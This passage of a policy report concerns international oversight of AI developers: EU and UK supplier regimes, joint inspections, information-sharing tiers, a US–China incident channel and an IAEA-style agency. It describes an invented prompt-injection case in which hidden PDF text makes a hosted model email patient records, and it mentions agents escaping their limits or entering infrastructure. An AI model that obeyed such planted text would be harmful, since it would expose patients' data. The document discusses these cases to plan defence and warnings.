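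2. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities combine the registers. They designate a supplier as critical by asking how much its failure would disrupt finance, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.
3. One of the three becomes the supplier's lead overseer, normally the one whose sector depends on it most.
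4. A joint examination team, with staff from the EU authorities and national ones, requests documents, interviews employees and inspects sites.
5. The lead overseer issues recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow them or explain why not, and the overseer can publish a refusal.
6. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service.

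A supplier that withholds information or blocks an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue, that is about $1.1 million a day and $200 million in total. The penalty doesn't apply to a supplier that cooperates fully and then rejects the recommendations, so the overseer has to rely on publicity and the threat to the supplier's customers.

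A designated supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months, or financial firms must stop using it. Overseers can inspect its sites abroad only if the supplier consents and the foreign government doesn't object. The United States could therefore stop an inspection of model weights in Virginia even if the developer consented.

The authorities published their first list in November 2025. It has 19 suppliers, among them the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing models. Google's cloud arm sells Google's own models, so one leading developer is at least partly covered. When a European bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the financial overseers supervise Amazon's cloud business but not Anthropic. Model developers could be added later, since the authorities revise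 the list every year and the registers should show how much banks depend on each developer. It is too early to tell whether the oversight makes suppliers more secure.

Britain has had a comparable regime for "critical third parties" since January 2025. The Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. Financial regulators can then set rules for those suppliers, investigate them and, if necessary, stop them from serving financial firms. A foreign supplier doesn't have to create a British subsidiary. A year after the regime began, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. Suppliers have no duties under the regime until they are designated, so it has no effect on them if ministers delay.

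### What carries over to models

| | SWIFT | Technology suppliers under the EU act | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | The banks that use it | Mostly outside shareholders | Outside shareholders |
| Overseers' hold | They supervise many of the owners | They supervise the customers | They supervise some customers, such as banks |
| Pace of change | Mostly planned well ahead | Frequent updates | New models every few months |
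| Host state's attitude | Belgium shares oversight willingly | Varies; many suppliers are American | The US guards its models as strategic assets |
| Earlier cooperation | Decades among central banks | Common EU law | A few years among testing institutes |

The EU act suggests that ownership, which looks like the biggest difference, matters less than it seems, because a government with no influence over a company's shareholders can still put pressure on its customers. This is easy in finance, where every bank already has a supervisor. For a model used in clinics, schools and small software firms, a government would have to create that influence, perhaps starting with public hospitals.

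Models change too quickly for overseers to copy the inspection cycle. A team that spends nine months examining one model may finish after customers have moved to its successor. Overseers should mostly examine practices that outlast individual models, such as how the developer controls access to weights, approves releases and finds incidents. The developer would tell them about major changes to these practices.

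Secrecy is a harder problem, but an overseer doesn't need to know everything. It needs the access records, the results of simulated attacks and the list of unfixed problems to judge whether a thief could copy the weights, but not the weights themselves, the training methods or the plans for the next model. Even this material would help a spy, so a host state will reasonably want to vet the people who read it.

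The remaining difficulty is political, because a dependent state can't assume that the host state will play the part Belgium plays for SWIFT. Belgium gains little by favouring SWIFT over its users, but the United States wants its developers to win a race with China and has told its own testing centre to protect American companies from foreign regulation. In June it also cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models without consulting the countries affected.

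### Comparing the options

| Option | Cost to the dependent state | Where its leverage comes from | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | Low | Public spending | Protect operators outside the contract |
| Local legal presence | Low for the state, higher for the developer | Access to the market | Reach weights, records or staff kept abroad |
| Joint oversight | Moderate, mainly specialists' pay | Several markets together, and the host's consent | Stop the host state from cutting off supply |
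| Recognition of others' audits | Very low | Almost none | Answer questions the auditor never asked |
| Guaranteed notice and continuity | Low, but needs the host's signature | A trade or security bargain with the host | Bind a host government that decides to break it |
| Domestic alternative | High to train a model; moderate to run an open-weight one | The ability to leave | Match the best models, or avoid flaws they share |

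Procurement is the best place to start, because it needs no new law and no foreign government's approval. Australia could write a 24-hour notice period into its next contract with OpenAI. But a contract only covers customers, and in the Medicare website case Services Australia was a victim, not a customer. A reporting law therefore has to cover organisations that have bought nothing from the developer.

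A regulator can fine a foreign developer's local subsidiary, but that subsidiary may employ only sales and legal staff. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including missing legal powers to get access to models and to halt dangerous activity. The committee wants a regulator that could pause risky training and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Britain could enforce a suspension of services at home, but it could hardly enforce a pause in training at a data centre in Texas.

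Some Australian security agencies want developers to train models in Australia, which they think would bring "access and influence". A data centre in Australia would be easier to inspect than one abroad, but it would also be another place to steal the weights from. The developers also want changes to copyright law in return. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that such changes would help to attract training, but the government has refused them an exemption and told them to negotiate licences. Australian musicians and writers could reasonably object to losing income in exchange for better access to a foreign company's security records.

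A developer's continuity clause can cover the planned retirement of a model, but not a government order like the one in June. A hospital in Brisbane or Lyon is protected from such an order only if the host state agrees to exempt vital services in friendly countries, and even then the host state could break that agreement in a crisis.

The best argument for having a domestic alternative is that it gives a country bargaining power. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* proposes a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies, large cloud providers and data centre operators to fund public computing. It argues that domestic capability would also make Australia a stronger partner in negotiations for access to the most advanced models. The Academy represents scientists who would use those computers, but its point about bargaining is sound, because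 a country can't credibly threaten to stop using a model it can't replace. Instead of training its own leading model, a country could keep a tested open-weight model, reserve enough computing capacity for ambulance dispatch and hospital records, and accept worse performance for a few weeks.

### A possible agreement

If the host state is willing to cooperate, an agreement covering one developer, or all the designated developers in one country, could have these terms.

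| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Members | The host state and about ten dependent states with full seats; any other dependent state can join a wider forum |
| Lead overseer | The host state's lead agency, with a deputy chosen by the dependent states for two years |
| Access | The deputy's vetted team joins every inspection, reads access records and incident files on site, and can ask for a test to be repeated; it doesn't see weights or training methods |
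| Notice of incidents | The developer tells the duty officer of each affected country within 24 hours of suspecting an incident, and updates the notice as it learns more |
| Notice of withdrawal | 180 days for a planned retirement; in an emergency, a confidential warning of at least two hours where this is safe |
| Continuity | The host treats members' listed vital services as it treats its own |
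| Disputes | A joint retest within 10 working days; then three independent experts decide within 30 days |
| Remedies | Members can publish an unresolved finding and then tell their own regulated operators to stop using the model |

The host's agency leads because it can give the developer orders and already handles the secrets. Because the agency may be too lenient with a national champion, the deputy watches for this and must be able to send a written dissent to all the members without the host's approval. The experts can settle whether a weakness exists or a fix works, but they couldn't realistically overrule the host on a question of national security. The agreement should therefore require the host to give notice and apply the continuity term even when such a question arises.

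Companies that report incidents also need protection. Australia's parliamentary committee suggests that regulators shouldn't be able to use a compulsory incident notice to penalise the company that sent it, although they could still investigate independently. Every member of a multinational agreement would need to accept that rule, because the threat of a fine from even one country could discourage companies from reporting frankly.

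In the Medicare case, the 24-hour term would have saved about four weeks, much like the domestic reporting deadline discussed earlier. Joint inspections might also have shortened the 54 days the company took to notice the break-in, if they had found that OpenAI wasn't reviewing its agents' activity quickly enough.

The United States now seems unlikely to sign. Dependent states could go ahead without it by copying the EU act. They would choose a lead overseer from among themselves, require the developer to answer the overseer's questions through a local subsidiary, and use their own operators' purchases as leverage. They would see less than if the United States signed, especially at sites there. But they would have common demands and trained staff ready if the US government later wanted something from them, such as help in stopping the theft of American models.

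Either version could turn into a formality. Members would see this if the host cited secrecy more and more often to refuse the deputy's requests, or if years passed without a dissent. An occasional practice notice, sent to every duty officer at night, would show whether the contacts still work.

### States too small to bargain alone

Small countries need to act together, as a hypothetical example shows. A developer earns $15 million a year in profit from each of six countries. If each country demands its own inspections, costing the developer $20 million a year per country, it would lose $5 million a year in each and might prefer to leave. If the six accept one shared inspection costing $35 million a year, the developer keeps $55 million of its $90 million profit and has good reason to stay.

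Sharing doesn't make losing the model any less harmful to those countries. If the disruption would cost each of them $50 million, the developer may decide that they are bluffing. They will bargain better if they also share a fallback, such as an open-weight model on computers with enough capacity to serve all six at once.

A country of two million people may also lack even one official who can judge a report on the security of model weights. It could second someone to a larger neighbour's inspection team, or pay a regional body to read the reports and explain what the country's hospitals should do. Recognising another country's audit makes sense for such a country if it can send questions before the audit and receives the list of unfixed problems that affect its own operators.

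Small states also need guaranteed seats, because large members may overlook them. When thieves robbed Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, the bank belonged to neither the group that oversaw SWIFT nor its wider forum. A model agreement could reserve two of its ten full seats for small states, which would choose their own representatives. Incident notices and security fixes should go to every country with affected operators, whether or not it has signed. If a clinic in a non-member country lacks a fix, attackers can practise there on the same model that members use.

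## Sharing security information between allied and rival governments

A government can safely tell any country to switch off a feature temporarily. It will be much more reluctant to explain how an attack works, how a spy got close to a developer's model weights, or what an unreleased model can do. A leak could help attackers, and the government often got this information from a company that expected confidentiality.

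### Three tiers of information

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes a way for the British and American testing institutes (both originally called AI Safety Institutes, or AISIs) to decide what to tell their foreign counterparts. Officials would ask whether the information contains company secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or endanger national security. They would also ask whether sharing it would have benefits, such as building trust or helping other institutes improve their work.

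| Tier | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by default | A definition of "AI incident" | It contains no secrets, and countries need a common definition to report incidents to each other |
| Judged case by case | A detailed method for testing a model's dangerous abilities | More institutes could run the test, but a criminal could use it to bring out the same abilities |
| Kept for highly trusted partners | A report on a break-in at a developer | It could show the next thief the way in |

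Information can change tiers. Until a model is released, its test results belong in the most restricted tier, because a competitor could profit from them. After release, officials decide their tier case by case.

Losing a company's trust could do as much harm as a leak. The British institute relies on voluntary access, so a developer that found its secrets circulating abroad could stop cooperating. Thurnherr also warns that institutes that share too much of their research may end up with a monoculture. If they all adopt one test, they may all miss the same flaw.

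The scheme's main weakness is its broad categories, which the paper acknowledges. A report on a break-in falls in the most restricted tier, even though it is among the most useful things a dependent state could receive. Thurnherr suggests that a less detailed version could go to more countries, so it makes sense to sort the parts of a report separately.

### One flaw report and five groups of countries

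In an invented case, the British institute finds that hidden text in a PDF can make a hosted American model email patient records to a stranger. The attack works in 4% of attempts. It also works on a Chinese open-weight model. Hospitals in 20 countries use one model or the other.

| Group | What it receives | What the others keep from it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States | The working attack, the test records and the developer's evidence of who has used it | Patients' details |
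| Their closest intelligence allies | Signs of the attack to look for, and intelligence about who is using it | The developer's internal records |
| Other countries with testing institutes in the same network | The affected versions, the success rate and, once the American model has a filter, a test to run in their own languages | Intelligence about the attackers |
| Other countries with affected hospitals | The affected versions, advice to stop the model sending email, and the date of the fix | How the attack works |
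| China | The same advice for its hospitals, and later a demonstration for the open-weight model's developer | Anything about the American model's defences |

The Chinese developer can't repair its model without learning how the attack works, and the same attack works on the American model. The British institute should therefore wait to send the demonstration to China until the American developer has installed a filter, which might take a few days. Hospitals that use the Chinese model would be exposed for longer, but they could protect themselves in the meantime by taking away its permission to send email.

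The table places countries by how much the others trust them, but a country that the others distrust may still badly need a warning if many of its hospitals use the model. Governments should therefore consider trust when deciding whether to share the explanation with a country, but should not withhold the advice for lack of trust.

### What allies already have

The testing institutes' main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

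The network ran its first joint test in late 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the test, which covered academic knowledge, hallucination and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, so two careful institutes might report different scores for the same model.

In the next exercise, led by Singapore, the members tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and an AI judge marked the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI judge's reliability varied too. A flaw that testers can't reproduce in English might therefore be easy to exploit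 in Kiswahili at a clinic in Kenya, so the larger institutes can learn from the smaller ones.

In July 2025 the network moved on to testing AI agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on hacking. The members were mainly studying how to run such tests, so the results are little help in judging which agents are safest.

These projects help the institutes understand each other's results, but they take months. A hospital under attack needs something faster.

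In May 2026 the cyber agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI agents. These five countries, often called the Five Eyes, have shared intelligence since the 1940s. Published guidance can help a hospital decide how to use an agent before anything goes wrong. But attackers can read it too, so it shouldn't describe flaws that developers haven't fixed. Agencies also can't use it to warn a particular hospital that it must act immediately.

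An operational warning channel needs a duty desk in each country, a short reporting form, a deadline for acknowledging messages and a rule about who else may see them. The five cyber agencies almost certainly have a similar channel for ordinary cyberattacks, but it isn't publicly known whether it covers model flaws. The quickest improvement would probably be to let the testing institutes, which understand those flaws, send urgent warnings through the agencies' desks, which are staffed at night.

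### The channel between the United States and China

Rival governments need to be able to explain accidents to each other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack.

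China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Trump met President Xi in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American text refers to "super intelligence" and puts the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text refers to AI and puts it "in November". The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but China's announcement didn't use it. The difference in dates hardly matters, but the different terms could cause confusion in an emergency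 unless the channel's forms define what they cover in both languages.

Neither announcement defined an incident or named the officials who would staff the channel. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He also expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release.

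Chinese commentators wanted more detail. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists subjects for the November meeting, including a shared scale of risks and rules on which incidents countries should report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. It also calls for more countries to have a voice. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), published in the Chinese business publication Caixin, suggests discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

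It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but no account of a meeting on that date had been found by early December. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was a leaders' meeting, separate from the dialogue led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng.

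The US and Chinese governments also gave different accounts of the Shenzhen meeting. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports Bessent's statement that the presidents had agreed AI should not take major military action on its own. The Czech site volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. Agreeing on a shared account would probably be harder during a security incident than after a calm conversation, so the two governments should agree on the wording of an incident notice in advance.

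The dialogue grew out of trade talks, which is a little worrying because a tariff dispute could interrupt it. Military contacts are more regular. American and Chinese defence officials met on crisis communications on 2 and 3 November and on safety at sea from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But even in these military contacts, a memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly.

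Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the United States and China need to talk regularly before a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Duty officers are more likely to answer an urgent message if they already exchange routine ones every week.

### What rivals can tell each other

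*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Should Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses joint research by whether it could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It finds that methods of verifying claims about AI and shared protocols are relatively suitable for cooperation. The same questions help governments decide which security information to share.

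| Information | What a rival could gain from it | Sensible policy |
|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers of duty officers | Very little | Share, and test them regularly |
| Notice that an agent has escaped its limits | Some idea of how well the sender monitors its developers | Share the basic facts |
| Fingerprint of a poisoned file that both countries use | Almost nothing | Share at once |
| General standards for testing models | Some technical knowledge | Share after review |
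| A working attack on an unfixed model | A weapon | Keep, unless the rival's developer must make the repair |
| How a developer protects its weights | A plan for stealing them | Keep |

A good first step would be for the United States and China to share warnings about unsafe files, because American companies use Chinese open-weight models and programmers in both countries download software from the same sites.

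Incident notices are harder because a government could present an attack as an accident. Suppose China finds an American AI agent in a power company's computers and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It expects the United States to report 80% of accidents within a day, but also to falsely report 20% of attacks as accidents in that time. If a notice arrives within a day, China's estimate of the probability that the break-in was an accident rises to 80%, and if none arrives, it falls to 20%. If China expected the United States to claim an accident equally often in both cases, a notice would not change its estimate.

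A notice is more believable if it contains facts the victim can check. The United States could list the network addresses the agent used, identify the accounts the agent had broken into, and say when it would shut the agent down. An attacker could not send the same message without giving up its access.

A channel between rival governments could also make it more dangerous for a developer to be slow to detect a break-in. If Australia's Medicare website had been Chinese and Beijing had expected notice within a day, Beijing might have suspected an attack when it heard nothing for the 54 days OpenAI took to detect the break-in. The deadline for giving notice should therefore run from discovery, and both governments should say openly that their developers may miss break-ins.

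In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The United States still relies largely on voluntary reports, so it could pass on only what its companies chose to disclose or its agencies found. Triolo also thinks the channel would need technical staff and that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

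The experts quoted by VOA suggest different thresholds for a notice. Triolo sees the likely trigger as an agent that gets into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo's threshold seems better for a first notice, because nobody may know on the first day how much harm the agent has done. The governments could reserve calls between ministers for cases that meet Chan's threshold.

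### Common reports or an inspection agency

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, calls for countries to coordinate their incident reporting and emergency response. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led the work. They reviewed public evidence of how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They also found clear gaps in cross-border exchanges and exercises.

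For incident reports to be useful abroad, countries would need to use common fields, such as the model's version, the time of the incident, the systems affected and whether the danger has stopped. They would also need to keep a list of emergency contacts up to date. Neither step requires a treaty or access to anyone's data centre. But the receiving country cannot verify most of the report, and a government that wants to hide an incident can choose not to report it.

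In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024; posted online in 2025) makes a much more ambitious proposal for an International AI Agency. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would grow out of the testing institutes' network, promote access to AI's benefits, check that countries followed agreed safeguards and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Countries without a certified system of regulation couldn't import the most advanced AI chips.

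Belfield argues that the nuclear comparison works because the largest training runs need huge, visible and expensive facilities. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the specialised goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This is a strong argument for inspecting the places where companies *train* models, though he concedes that it would be much weaker if training no longer needed so much computing power in one place.

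It doesn't help much with weights that already exist. Nuclear inspectors can use a material balance:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 510 kg. If inspectors find 502 kg, then 8 kg is missing, which is roughly what the IAEA assumes a country would need for a first bomb. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, although measurement errors complicate the sum.

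Someone who steals a model's weights takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts authorised copies will find the same number before and after the theft. Copies are also easy to hide. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A single server with eight recent AI chips can run it, so inspectors who watch for enormous data centres wouldn't notice it.

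Inspectors would also be a risk. An inspector allowed to read a model's weights might be able to take a copy, whereas a nuclear inspector doesn't acquire plutonium by counting it. An agency could more safely inspect access records, locks and the results of simulated thefts. These checks would show whether a developer's weights were likely to be stolen, but not whether someone else already had a copy.

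Access to chips may not be enough to persuade China to join. According to Mint, Bessent said China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it is developing its own. A country that expects to make adequate chips has less reason to accept foreign inspectors in exchange for imports.

Common reports and contacts are therefore the better first project, even though they can't stop a determined government from cheating. Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades. An agency to inspect large training runs may still be worth building over that time, and it would need agreed definitions and reliable contacts anyway.

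### What the United Nations can add

Most countries belong neither to the testing institutes' network nor to the US–China dialogue. The UN can reach them all, and in 2024 its members launched a global directory in which each government can name a diplomat and a technical expert to contact about serious cyber incidents. Expanding the directory to cover AI incidents would require few additional resources and would give small countries a first point of contact.

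The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helps countries set up national computer incident response teams. It could train those teams to act on security warnings about AI models and translate the public ones, which might help a clinic in Laos more than another set of principles would.

The UN's scientific panel on AI can give governments without their own testers an independent summary of the evidence, but it reports only once a year, so it can't handle urgent flaws. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over US objections. Dependent states can press for notice of flaws and access to fixes at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which also meets once a year.

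No UN body can order an American or Chinese developer to repair a model, and both countries can veto Security Council action. Anything sent to all 193 members will also reach rivals and probably attackers. The UN should therefore handle contact details, common definitions and advice that is safe to publish, and leave the sharing of working attacks to smaller groups. A country outside those groups would still need a direct contact at the developer or in the host state, for example to ask why its hospitals had to switch off an AI system.
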